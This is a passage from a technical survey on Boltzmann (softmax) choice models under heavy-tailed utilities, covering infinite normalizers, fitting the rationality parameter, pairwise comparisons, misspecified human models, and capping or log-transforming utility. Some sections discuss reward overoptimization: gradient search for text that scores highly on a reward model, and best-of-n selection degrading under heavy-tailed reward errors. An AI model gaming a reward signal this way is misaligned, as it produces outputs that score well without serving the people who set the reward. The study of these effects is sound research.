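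Zhou (2026) shows in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* how easily these fits go wrong. He used toxicity scores for text from four language models, but the same problems apply to rewards. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which left only 100 scores above the threshold, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Every pilot condition had passed a goodness-of-fit test. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold in each condition.

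The toxicity scores were also probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so exp(βU) has a finite mean for every β. Yet the fits above the 95th percentile gave ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which corresponds to a power law with an infinite or nearly infinite mean. For one model the estimate was 1.21 above the 95th percentile and −1.01 above the 99th. Zhou's remedy is to convert the probabilities to log-odds, which gave ξ between −0.18 and 0 above the 99th percentile. This measures the tail of the log-odds, so it is the right check only if the choice model uses the log-odds as the utility. He also recommends reporting ξ over a range of thresholds, because one apparent difference between two models appeared at only one threshold.

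### Why no sample is conclusive

A distribution can have an infinite Z because of options too rare to appear in the sample. If none of 30,000 draws comes from a heavy-tailed component, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that that component's share is below about 1 in 10,000, and a share of one in a billion is enough to make Z infinite.

Gui and colleagues prove a version of this for best-of-n, where a chooser takes the highest-scoring of n draws. The top share δ of scores has almost no effect until n is around 1/δ, so good results up to one sample size don't guarantee good results at larger ones. In their simulations, reward errors from a Student t distribution with 2.5 degrees of freedom caused quality to decline within 512 draws, but errors with 30 degrees of freedom, which also have a power-law tail, did not.

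Mistaking a bounded distribution for a heavy-tailed one is just as hard to rule out. However heavy a sample's tail looks, a distribution capped slightly above the sample's largest value fits the data equally well and has a finite Z for every β. A tail measurement therefore describes only the range the sample covered, and extending it further requires assuming something about what the options are and how their utilities arise.

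### Searching for extreme options

A direct search can find options that sampling practically never would. With a language model, the analyst can compute the probability μ(x) of any text x the search finds. Z(β) is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least μ(x) exp(βU(x)). A search can therefore show that Z is large, but a failed search does not show that Z is small.

Kwa and colleagues ran a search of this kind on the reward model Starling 7B, using gradients to choose which tokens to change. The best text had a reward of 2.24, but its probability under the base model, Llama 7B-chat, was exp(−1,339.7). They consider a policy that produces this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama is 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6), or 13.35 nats, and its mean reward is higher by only about 0.026. (The arithmetic works if Llama's own mean reward is −0.333, although the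 paper's formula has the opposite sign.)

This is a very small gain in reward for 13.35 nats. With the same number of nats, a policy could sample only from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses by reward, which would raise the mean by about 4.9 standard deviations if rewards are normally distributed.

At β = 10, a text this improbable would need a reward about 134 above the mean for its term in Z to match even the lower bound on Z, exp(β × mean reward). The text the search found was 2.6 above the mean. Many individually negligible texts could still add up, though, and Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out a tail heavy enough to cause trouble.

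### Measurements on reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that are now old, Starling 7B and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. Pythia's rewards looked normal. Starling's were heavier-tailed than normal, and the exponential plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate of 1/α was about 0.20 over part of its range, which corresponds to an α of about 5. The exponential row of the Hill table passes through the same value, so the estimate does not distinguish a power-law tail from an exponential one.

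Kwa and colleagues then used Starling to score 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards were close to normally distributed, with a longer lower tail. The Hill plot did not stabilize, and the exponential plot bent downward. They give this result more weight because Llama is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

Later measurements mostly agree. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) found in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* that the reward distribution had an irregular main body but an upper tail close to normal. *BEACON* (2025) reports roughly normal rewards with occasional very low outliers, which are harmless to Z when β is positive. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the rewards for all four prompts examined were skewed toward low values (skewness between −0.75 and −0.22), and their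 quantile plots departed visibly from a normal distribution.

| Source | Reward model | Options scored | Shape of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random token sequences | close to normal |
| Kwa and colleagues | Starling 7B | 30,000 random token sequences | heavier than normal, otherwise ambiguous |
| Kwa and colleagues | Starling 7B | 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat | close to normal, longer lower tail |
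| *BEACON* | Nemotron | responses to individual questions | roughly normal, some low outliers |
| Li and colleagues | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 5,000 completions of each of two partial solutions to a competition problem | upper tail close to normal |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | a fixed "gold" reward model | 8,192 responses to each of four prompts | not normal, longer lower tail |

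Zhang and colleagues likewise say that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like their training prompts. To study heavy tails, the researchers had to add them artificially.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, computed Hill estimates from 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found everything from light to heavy tails. This is only an apparent exception, because they scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which makes every distribution bounded and Z finite at every β. They apply the estimator to the gap below the maximum, so "heavy-tailed" in their sense means that many responses score close to the maximum. They also warn that the estimates can be very noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

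There is no good evidence that a standard reward model has a heavy upper tail on ordinary text. The evidence against one is limited, however, because 5,000 draws provide little information about events rarer than 1 in 5,000, and an optimized policy may produce such events all the time. Also, a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that its error is light-tailed.

### Estimating Z by sampling

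Estimating Z directly by averaging exp(βU) over the sample, without measuring the tail, can be misleading. The average is finite for any sample, even when Z is infinite. The Pareto menus in the previous section are in effect such samples, and their Z barely changed between 100 and 1,000 options but was astronomically large at a million. With 1,000 draws, the apparent standard error is about 0.05, so an analyst who stopped there would think the estimate had converged.

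Sampling can also fail when Z is finite. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and τ = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z takes about 10^40 samples. A direct calculation gives a larger number. The variance of exp(βU) is exp(β²) − 1 times its squared mean, so with β = 1/τ = 10, reducing the standard error to the size of Z takes about exp(100), or 3 × 10^43, samples.

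Variance is a strict criterion because a few extremely large estimates dominate it, but the estimator does little better under a more lenient one. The true Z here is exp(50), and half of it comes from options with utility above 10, which occur about once in 10^23 draws. A typical sample of 10,000 draws gives an estimate near exp(29), which is too low by a factor of about a billion. The largest draw in that sample accounts for about 85% of the estimate, which is a useful warning sign. But for the Pareto with 1,000 draws, the largest draw's share is only 3.5%, so a small share doesn't guarantee that the estimate is reliable.

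Fitting a normal tail and using the formula for Z avoids the sampling problem, but the result depends heavily on the fit. If the estimated standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, log Z rises from 50 to 60.5. The calculation also assumes a light tail, which is what the analyst wanted to check.

### Infinite and intractable normalizers

Robotics papers often call the normalizer intractable, meaning that it is finite but too hard to compute. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) study a robot that infers a person's reward from demonstrated trajectories. They sort earlier methods into those that ignore the normalizer, those that estimate it from random trajectories, and those that replace it with its largest term.

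One of their examples shows why the choice matters. A person demonstrates an angle s for carrying a cup, from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical). The robot starts out considering two rewards equally likely: −5(s + 1), which favors horizontal, and −(π/2 − s), which favors vertical. Suppose the person holds the cup horizontally and β = 1. With the exact normalizers, the robot's probability that the person wants the cup horizontal is 95%. If the robot ignores the normalizers, the probability is only 3%, because the first reward is lower at every angle. Replacing each normalizer with its largest term gives 83%, and this approximation becomes exact as β grows.

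Hoegerman and Losey propose Double Metropolis–Hastings, which simulates trajectories from the choice model so that the unknown normalizers cancel. When Z is finite, more computation brings both this method and the sampling estimate closer to the correct answer. When Z is infinite, there is no choice distribution to simulate, the sample average never converges, and the largest term is also infinite if utility is unbounded on the available options. Ignoring the normalizer is the most dangerous option because it still produces an answer, and the output contains no sign that the model does not exist.

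### Where heavy-tailed utilities might come from

If a measured quantity has a heavy tail, so does a utility proportional to it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Wealth and the cost-effectiveness of charitable interventions may also be heavy-tailed, but an analyst should measure the tail over the actual options before assuming a power law.

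De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers a more extreme, theoretical case in which an agent doesn't know how its environment turns inputs into outputs. The agent gives positive probability to every computable rule that fits its finite set of observations. The probabilities may shrink along the list of rules, but no faster than some computable function, a condition that a prior favoring simple rules can satisfy. De Blanc proves that if the absolute value of the agent's utility is at least some unbounded computable function of the output, the expected utility of every untried input is undefined.

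The proof uses the fact that, among the first n computable rules, the largest output for a given input exceeds any computable function of n infinitely often. The rules' probabilities shrink only at a computable rate, so infinitely many terms in the sum for expected utility have size 1 or more, and the sum cannot converge. A computable utility therefore has well-defined expected values under such a prior only if it is bounded.

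Here the heavy tail is within each option, so the utilities U(x) needed to compute Z are already undefined. The same argument applies across options if the options are computable rules, μ is a prior of this kind, and utility is nonnegative, computable and unbounded. The mean utility under μ is then infinite, and Z is also infinite for every positive β because exp(βU) is always greater than βU.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) lists several ways to make expected utility converge for an agent whose utility depends on what it perceives. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions. An uncomputable utility can also work. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but its expected value is finite. De Blanc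 thinks a bounded utility may be the simplest solution.

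## Inferring rationality and reward from choices when utilities are heavy-tailed

Analysts usually estimate β from someone's choices by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes those choices most probable. On a finite menu this nearly always gives an estimate, even if the utilities follow a heavy-tailed distribution. When they do, the estimate depends mostly on how good the best option is, even if the person never picks it.

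### Fitting β by maximum likelihood

Suppose a person makes n choices x₁, …, x_n from one menu with known utilities. The log-likelihood is

L(β) = Σ [log μ(x_i) + βU(x_i)] − n log Z(β)

The derivative of log Z(β) is the model's mean utility, because differentiating exp(βU) brings down a factor of U. Setting the derivative of L to zero therefore gives

(1/n) Σ U(x_i) = E_β[U]

The best β makes the model's mean utility equal the observed mean, and nothing else about the choices affects it. The second derivative of L is −n times the variance of utility under the model, so L has only one peak, and the standard error of β is about 1/√(n·variance). In the earlier example with utilities 0, 1 and 2, an observed mean of 1.575 gives β = 1, with a standard error of about 0.15 after 100 choices.

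All this assumes the analyst knows the utilities. Choices alone determine only the product of β and the utility scale, so the analyst has to calibrate β on a known reward, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues do this by telling people which reward to pursue. In their simulations, four calibration rewards with five answers each were enough for the fitted β to work about as well as the true one. When the simulated person was noisy, the fitted β worked much better than the common default of β = 1.

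If the menu stays the same, changes in β can reflect changes in the chooser. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) fitted β for 30 people and found that it rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time they had to decide.

### Why a skilled chooser looks random

If a person always picks the option at the 99th percentile and utilities are Pareto with α = 2, the chosen option has utility 10 whatever the size of the menu. The next table gives the fitted β for menus of different sizes, with μ uniform and each option's utility set to the median for its rank.

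| Number of options | Best utility | Fitted β | Best option's share of choices in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38 | 0.154 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 120 | 0.055 | 6.0% |
| 100,000 | 380 | 0.020 | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,201 | 0.0073 | 0.63% |

The person is equally selective on every menu, but the fitted β falls by a factor of 20. An analyst comparing people with different menus would conclude that those with more options choose more randomly.

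A rough calculation explains the pattern. Random choice gives a mean utility of about 2, so the model has to find another 8 units somewhere. Nearly all of them come from the best option, whose utility is u_max, so its share of choices must be about 8/u_max. That share is also roughly exp(βu_max)/N, where N is the number of options. Equating the two gives

β ≈ log(8N/u_max) / u_max

The fitted β is 0.054 for 10,000 options and 0.0073 for a million. It goes to zero as the number of options grows because u_max grows like √N.

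With a light tail, the estimate converges as the menu grows. If utilities are exponential with the same mean of 2, the 99th-percentile option has utility 9.2. The fitted β is about 0.47 for 10,000 options and 0.41 for a million, and it approaches 0.39 on longer menus.

Under the Pareto distribution, the fitted β also varies a lot between menus of the same size. The best utility exceeds 441 in one in 20 menus of 10,000 options. Raising the best option's utility to 441 while leaving the others unchanged lowers the fitted β from 0.055 to 0.012, even though the person still picks the same option.

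Nor can the analyst carry a fitted β over to a different menu. With the 0.055 from the 10,000-option menu, the model predicts that the same person would practically always pick the best of a million options, which has utility 1,201. With the 0.0073 from the million-option menu, it predicts an average utility of 2.05 on the 10,000-option menu, where random choice gives 1.99. The person gets 10 on both. (A rationality parameter based on the rank of the chosen option would be the same on every menu.)

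### What the fitted model predicts

The fitted model matches the person's average utility, but its choices are very different. On the menu of 10,000 options, it picks the best option 6% of the time. Otherwise it chooses almost at random, and half of all its choices have a utility below about 1.5. About 91% of its choices are worse than the option the person always picks. On the million-option menu, it picks the best option about once in 158 choices and is even closer to random the rest of the time.

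This is a finite version of the earlier maximum-entropy failure, because a model that only has to match the mean does so by putting a little probability on an extreme option.

The model has learned little about the person, since it makes their actual choice only 1.43 times as probable as random choice does on the 10,000-option menu, and 1.05 times as probable on the million-option menu. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because the observed mean is already exactly 10.

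An analyst can detect the problem by comparing the spread of the chosen utilities as well as their mean. With 10,000 options, the standard deviation is zero for this person and about 29 in the fitted model. Real people's choices vary more than this person's, but anyone whose choices average 10 on that menu gets the same β, including someone who picks evenly among options with utilities between 8 and 12. Plotting the chosen utilities against the model's predictions would show the mismatch.

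### Comparing candidate rewards

When the utilities are unknown, the analyst compares candidate utility functions by how probable they make the observed choices. Each candidate U_θ has its own normalizer, and if its utilities are heavy-tailed over an infinite option set, that normalizer is infinite and the candidate's likelihood is undefined. Treating 1/∞ as zero would rule the candidate out regardless of which choices were observed.

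On a finite menu, the likelihood exists but depends on options the person did not pick. For example, two candidate utility functions might rank all the options identically, but one gives Pareto utilities with α = 2 and the other gives exponential utilities with the same mean of 2. At β = 0.1, picking the 99th-percentile option is about equally likely under both if the menu has 1,000 options. With 10,000 options, it is 13 times as likely under the exponential candidate, and with a million, about 10^46 times as likely.

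Under the model, this is fair evidence, since someone with β = 0.1 would hardly pass up an option worth 1,201. But it is only as good as the assumption that β is 0.1. If the analyst fits β separately for each candidate, the exponential one is still favoured, by a factor of about 7 per choice on the 10,000-option menu and 8 on the million-option menu. Fitting β this way removes the absurd odds, but the model still penalizes the heavy-tailed candidate for a pattern of choices that it cannot produce.

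If both candidate utility functions are heavy-tailed and the menu is long, the best option under each candidate contributes nearly all of that candidate's normalizer. The log-likelihood of a choice is then approximately β[U_θ(x) − max U_θ], apart from a term that is the same for both. The inference therefore favours the candidate under which the chosen option falls least short of the best one, so a candidate can be favoured just because it gives no option a utility far above the rest.

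Ghosal and colleagues prove a related result about overestimating β. When someone makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls at least as fast as exp(−β·gap), where the gap is the shortfall from the best option. The person's gap on the 10,000-option menu is about 110, so an analyst who uses the default β = 1 gives each choice a probability below 10^−47 under the true utilities, and almost any light-tailed candidate would have a higher likelihood.

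They recommend erring toward a low β because it makes the analyst less confident in a mistaken inference. A low β is still safer when utilities are heavy-tailed, but it discards most of the evidence. On the million-option menu, even the best-fitting β makes each choice only 5% more likely under the true reward than under random choice, so it takes about 14 choices to double the odds in favor of the true reward.

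The result can also depend on how the analyst approximates the normalizer. If the analyst estimates it from a random 1,000 of the million options, the Pareto candidate's estimate is usually far too small, as in the earlier sampling example, and the two candidates again look equally good. Hoegerman and Losey prove that as β grows, replacing the normalizer with its largest term becomes at least as accurate as sampling, because a finite sample may miss the best trajectory. With heavy tails, the best option can make up most of the normalizer even at a small β.

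Another test of the approximations used 100 simulated people, each giving three demonstrations, in three robot tasks. Ignoring the normalizer gave the largest errors, and Double Metropolis–Hastings gave the smallest. Double Metropolis–Hastings also did best in a study with ten real users. Robot arms have limited reach, so utilities in these tasks are bounded and the normalizers are finite. The experiments show that errors in a finite normalizer matter, but they don't test what happens when the normalizer diverges.

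*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) offers a more direct parallel to the heavy-tail problem. It studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In one example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging. A robot that thinks the shopper also saw the cheap ones concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

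In their experiments, a simulated person picked the best available demonstration in one of four 20-by-20 grids. For each kind of mistake about the menu, they tried six random pairs of menus per grid. The median loss was zero for every kind, so most mistakes were harmless. The largest losses came when the two menus only partly overlapped and the best option was on the robot's menu but not the person's. These were about ten times the largest losses from the most similar kinds of mistake.

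Their utilities were bounded, but a heavy tail makes the same mistake easier to make and more damaging. If the analyst adds one option with utility 200 to the 10,000-option Pareto menu at β = 0.055, the normalizer rises from 1.2 to 7.2, and every other option's probability falls to a sixth of what it was. The person may never have seen the added option. It is hard to be sure that someone considered every item on a menu of thousands, and the analyst has to be sure about the best ones.

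### Pairwise comparisons

Comparing two options at a time avoids the infinite normalizer, but the probability that the worse option wins quickly becomes too small to measure as the utility difference grows. In the Bradley–Terry model, this probability is 1/(1 + exp(d)), where d is β times the difference between the two utilities.

| d | Worse option wins | Standard error of d after 1,000 comparisons |
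|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | usually no finite estimate |

At d = 10, there is a 96% chance that the better option wins all 1,000 comparisons. If it does, the likelihood keeps rising as d increases, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. The data show only, with 95% confidence, that d is above about log(n/3), or 5.8 for n = 1,000. In general, n comparisons of a pair can't measure a utility difference much beyond log(n)/β. Doubling the largest measurable difference requires squaring the number of comparisons.

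Noisier judges (smaller β) make large utility differences measurable, but their choices between similar options are nearly random. At β = 0.01, the better of two options that differ by 1 is chosen only 50.25% of the time, and it takes about 160,000 comparisons for that difference to exceed two standard errors. For any β, the smallest difference that n comparisons can detect is about 4/(β√n), and the largest they can measure is about log(n)/β. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is about √n·log(n)/4, which is 55 for 1,000 comparisons and 230 for 10,000. Since β cancels, changing it shifts the range of measurable differences without changing this ratio.

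Other studies report similar saturation. *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2018) reports that raising β above about 10 has little further visible effect on simulated choices. Hoegerman and Losey found that simulated people chose almost completely at random below β = 5 and always optimally above β = 25. These thresholds depend on the units of utility.

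One remedy is to compare options that are close together and add up the estimated differences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) supports this with an error bound that becomes very large when the preference probability is near 0 or 1. At β = 1, an analyst could measure a utility difference of 990 by comparing about 200 pairs of neighbouring options that differ by 5. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, the standard error of the total would be about 5.5.

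This works only if there are intermediate options, which are often missing at the top of a heavy tail. On the Pareto menu of 10,000 options, the best two have utilities of 120 and 77. On the million-option menu, they have utilities of 1,201 and 772. Under the exponential distribution with the same mean, the best two differ by about 1.8 at either menu size, which is easy to measure at β = 1.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) finds that a reward with large margins is easier to learn. This is consistent with saturation if the goal is to rank the options, because a few answers are enough to show which option is better when the difference is large. Estimating the size of that difference takes far more answers, and a Boltzmann model over many options requires that estimate.

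Careless answers can hide the size of large differences. The RLHF survey describes a model by Christiano and colleagues in which people answer at random 10% of the time and follow the Boltzmann model otherwise. The worse option then wins at least 5% of comparisons. If the analyst fits a plain Bradley–Terry model to one pair, d never appears larger than log 19, about 2.9, whether the true difference is 10 or 1,000. Including random answers in the model removes this bias, but the analyst still can't measure the size of a large difference.

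*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the fitted utilities also depend on which pairs people compared. Suppose there are three options, and someone picks the better of any two 90% of the time, however far apart they are. If the data include only neighbouring pairs, the fitted difference between best and worst is 4.4 (in units of 1/β). It is 2.2 if the data include only the best–worst pair, and 3.3 if they include all three pairs equally often. The shape of a learned reward's tail can therefore depend on how the analyst chose the pairs.

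Horter and colleagues vary β between comparisons according to how likely a bias is. On a test set covering 29 cognitive biases, their model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any fine-tuning and about 1.7% for models trained on the same data with a fixed β. The gain depended on how well the judge model detected the biases. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for four types where the judge was close to guessing.

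Their experiments don't involve heavy-tailed utilities. When utilities differ greatly, a low β can increase a comparison's influence instead of reducing it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison that agrees with the current ranking pushes the two utilities apart with a force of β/(1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ is their current difference. At Δ = 10, the force is 0.027 for β = 0.1 but only 0.000045 for β = 1, so a comparison that the analyst meant to discount pushes about 600 times harder than a trusted one. Multiplying the comparison's log-likelihood by a small weight, with β unchanged, avoids this.

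### Experiments and theorems on wrong human models

Most research on incorrect human models concerns biased people and bounded rewards. It shows that much can go wrong even when rewards are not heavy-tailed.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and over-optimism. They used 20 random environments with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Inference was usually much better when the model included the right kind of bias, even if the bias's assumed strength was somewhat wrong.

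They also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour if the analyst models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so their behaviour gave only 0.004 nats of information about the reward. The behaviour of drivers who planned three steps ahead gave 0.696 nats, about half the amount needed to identify the reward.

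One of their theorems shows that a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities can reveal how much better one option is than another, and in some cases identify the reward completely, whereas a perfectly rational person's choices reveal only which option is best. But the theorem assumes that the analyst knows those probabilities exactly. With n observed choices, the analyst can't distinguish between differences that are all well above log(n)/β, so the extra information is mostly unavailable for the top of a heavy tail.

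*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives a similar contrast for people who are still learning. If the analyst assumes only that a learner's average regret goes to zero, they can infer the preferred action in each state but nothing general about the others. If the learner is Boltzmann-rational, the analyst can bound the error in the inferred reward, with a bound that depends on how often the learner visited each state. These bounds rely on people sometimes taking worse actions, which they almost never do when those actions are far worse.

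Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a fitted β can compensate for biases that the model leaves out. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and with people who focus on the most intense moments, but not with over-optimistic people. For optimism, the best β varied with the reward, so a value calibrated on one reward didn't suit another. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved inference from demonstrations that were deliberately hard to give, but made little difference for comparisons. All these rewards were on small grids, where no single option could dominate as one does on the Pareto menus.

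The Boltzmann model can also fail when the reward is known. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) tested it on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in three kitchen layouts. The model predicted their next actions no better than random guessing. One reason is that people repeat their mistakes. If someone takes a longer route to work four days in a row, the model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth.

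The alternative model gives each policy (a rule for how to act in every situation) a probability proportional to the exponential of β times its expected reward. Each observed action updates these probabilities, so the model can learn a person's habit during a single game of under three minutes. It predicted people's actions nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of human play.

This would help with our 99th-percentile chooser, whose picks are consistent but suboptimal. After the same pick has appeared many times, the model would predict it again. But the model still requires a normalizer, now over policies, which can diverge if expected reward is heavy-tailed across them. The game in the experiments had bounded rewards, so this problem didn't arise.

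*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the situation, so a person can be reliable in familiar states and careless in others. The paper recovers the parameters of simulated people in a small grid, but Lerner did not run the planned tests on human data. Letting β vary doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails, because every positive β gives an infinite normalizer. The analyst would have to set β to zero wherever the utilities are heavy-tailed, which amounts to assuming that the person ignores utility there.

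Some theorems on misspecification are more reassuring than others, mainly because they make different assumptions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Their construction alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also prove that if the log-probability of each action curves downward in the reward parameters at a rate of at least c, the expected squared error in those parameters is at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour.

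Both results assume bounded rewards. The second still applies to a finite menu, but a heavy tail can make c so small that the bound is useless. When only β is unknown, the curvature is the variance of utility under the model. For the million-option Pareto menu at β = 0.1, the best option is chosen almost every time, and the variance is about 4 × 10^−14. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats then guarantees only that the squared error in β is at most about 5 × 10^11.

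Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. They conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to every kind of misspecification in a single framework.

Skalse and Abate show that if people discount future rewards other than exponentially, as experiments suggest they do, it may not be possible to infer enough about the reward from their behaviour to find the best policy, even with a correct model of that behaviour. In one of their examples, a person buys a gym membership intending to exercise and then prefers to go home. The result holds with finitely many states and actions, so it does not depend on heavy tails and would remain if every normalizer were finite.

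*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead collects behaviour on tasks with known rewards and trains a model to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. This method needs no choice model and therefore no normalizer. However, the training tasks must resemble the new one, and if the training set has few extreme options, the model can learn little about how people respond to them.

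## Changing the utility scale: caps, logarithms and proportional error

An analyst can keep the exponential form by transforming the utility that goes into it. Capping utility makes the normalizing constant Z finite at every value of the rationality parameter β, and replacing utility with its logarithm often makes Z finite for some range of β. Each change adds an assumption about the chooser that has to be defended separately.

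### Caps and other bounded functions

Suppose options with utility above a cap c remain available but are treated as having utility c. The model's predictions then depend on the cap, as they did in the earlier example that excluded those options. For the Pareto distribution with α = 2 and β = 0.1, a cap of 100 puts 1 in 10,000 of the base distribution at the cap, and those options receive 53% of the choices. With a cap of 200, the share at the cap falls to 1 in 40,000, but those options receive 89% of the choices. The average capped utility of the chosen options rises from 68 to 199.

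The weight of the capped options in Z is exp(βc)/c². Once βc exceeds 2, raising the cap increases this weight, even though fewer options reach the cap. The cap also affects the fitted β. For a person whose choices have an average utility of 10, it is 0.065 under the first cap and 0.036 under the second.

Keeping βc small avoids this, but then the model can't describe a selective chooser. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest utilities, no option's probability can be more than exp(βR) times its base probability. At βR = 5 that factor is 148. βR must be at least 13 for the best millionth of the options to get half of all choices.

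A smooth bounded function such as U/(U + s), which is a logistic sigmoid of log(U/s), avoids ties among the highest utilities. But the choice of s now matters as the choice of cap did, because utilities far above s are all mapped close to 1. With s = 10, utilities of 10, 100 and 1,000 become 0.50, 0.91 and 0.99. At β = 5 and equal base probabilities, the second option is 7.7 times as likely to be chosen as the first, but the third is only 1.5 times as likely as the second.

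The bound has to apply to each option's utility. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the chooser's average utility doesn't help. In the earlier example, moving 1 in 100,000 of the probability to options above a million raises mean utility from 2 to about 22 and adds only 0.00015 nats of KL divergence. If a chooser maximizes f(E[U]) − KL, with f(u) = u/(u + 10), the move raises the first term by 0.52, from 0.17 to 0.69. If the chooser maximizes E[f(U)] − KL instead, the move raises the first term by at most 0.00001, which is less than the KL divergence it adds.

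Because the average is bounded, the objective can no longer exceed 1, but the chooser can get arbitrarily close to 1 with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. So there is still no best policy, and the nearly optimal ones are almost identical to μ.

### The ratio rule

If log U replaces U, the exponential becomes a power:

p(x) = μ(x) U(x)^γ / E_μ[U^γ]

Here γ is the rationality parameter. The odds between two options now depend on the ratio of their utilities, so the formula is called the ratio rule, or Luce's rule, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce.

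*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) states Luce's choice axiom for a menu A and a smaller menu B inside it. The probability of choosing an option in B from A must equal the probability of choosing it from B, times the probability that the choice from A falls in B. If every option has a positive probability, the axiom holds exactly when the probabilities are proportional to some positive score. Both exp(βU) and U^γ are such scores, so the axiom allows either. Pitis gets the exponential because his Policy IIA also requires the odds to depend on the utility difference.

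For a Pareto tail, the density of utility is αx^(−α−1) for x ≥ 1, and the normalizer is

E_μ[U^γ] = ∫₁^∞ α x^(γ−α−1) dx = α/(α − γ)

if γ is below α. Otherwise the integral is infinite. The chosen utilities are again Pareto, with the smaller index α − γ. This is the exponential case from earlier in another form, because the logarithm of a Pareto utility is exponential with rate α.

| γ, for α = 2 | Tail index of chosen utilities | Median | Mean | Share of choices above 10 |
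|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 8% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 | infinite | 32% |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1,024 | infinite | 79% |
| 2 or more | model does not exist | – | – | – |

For γ between α − 1 and α, the probabilities exist but the chooser's expected utility is infinite. Fitting still works, because maximum likelihood now matches the average of log U. For the person who always picks the 99th-percentile option, the fitted γ is about 1.87 on a menu of 10,000 options and 1.66 on a menu of a million, and it approaches 1.57 on longer menus. The fitted β fell by a factor of more than 7 between the same two menus. (For Pareto utilities, the ratio rule coincides with a rank-based model, which is why it is so much more stable.)

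The ratio rule exists for every γ if utilities are lognormal, but it may exist for no positive γ if their tail is much heavier than a power law. For example, if the share of options above x is 1/(1 + log x), then log U is itself heavy-tailed, so the normalizer is infinite for every positive γ.

A milder transformation than the logarithm doesn't make Z finite for a Pareto tail. For example, the square root of a Pareto utility with α = 2 is a Pareto utility with α = 4, so Z is still infinite. The same is true of U^λ for any positive λ.

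The ratio rule also needs positive utilities and a meaningful zero. At γ = 1.5, the odds of choosing an option worth 20 over one worth 10 are 2.8 to 1. Adding 10 to both utilities lowers the odds to 1.8 to 1. Money, hours and lives saved have a natural zero, but the scores from a reward model trained on comparisons don't. Neither does a utility function inferred from choices between gambles, since adding a constant to it changes none of those choices.

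For costs, the corresponding rule weights each option by cost^(−γ), which may not define a probability distribution even when the Boltzmann model does. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, utility (minus cost) is at most zero, so the Boltzmann model exists at every β. But the mean of cost^(−γ) is infinite for γ ≥ 1, because costs can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### Multiplicative errors

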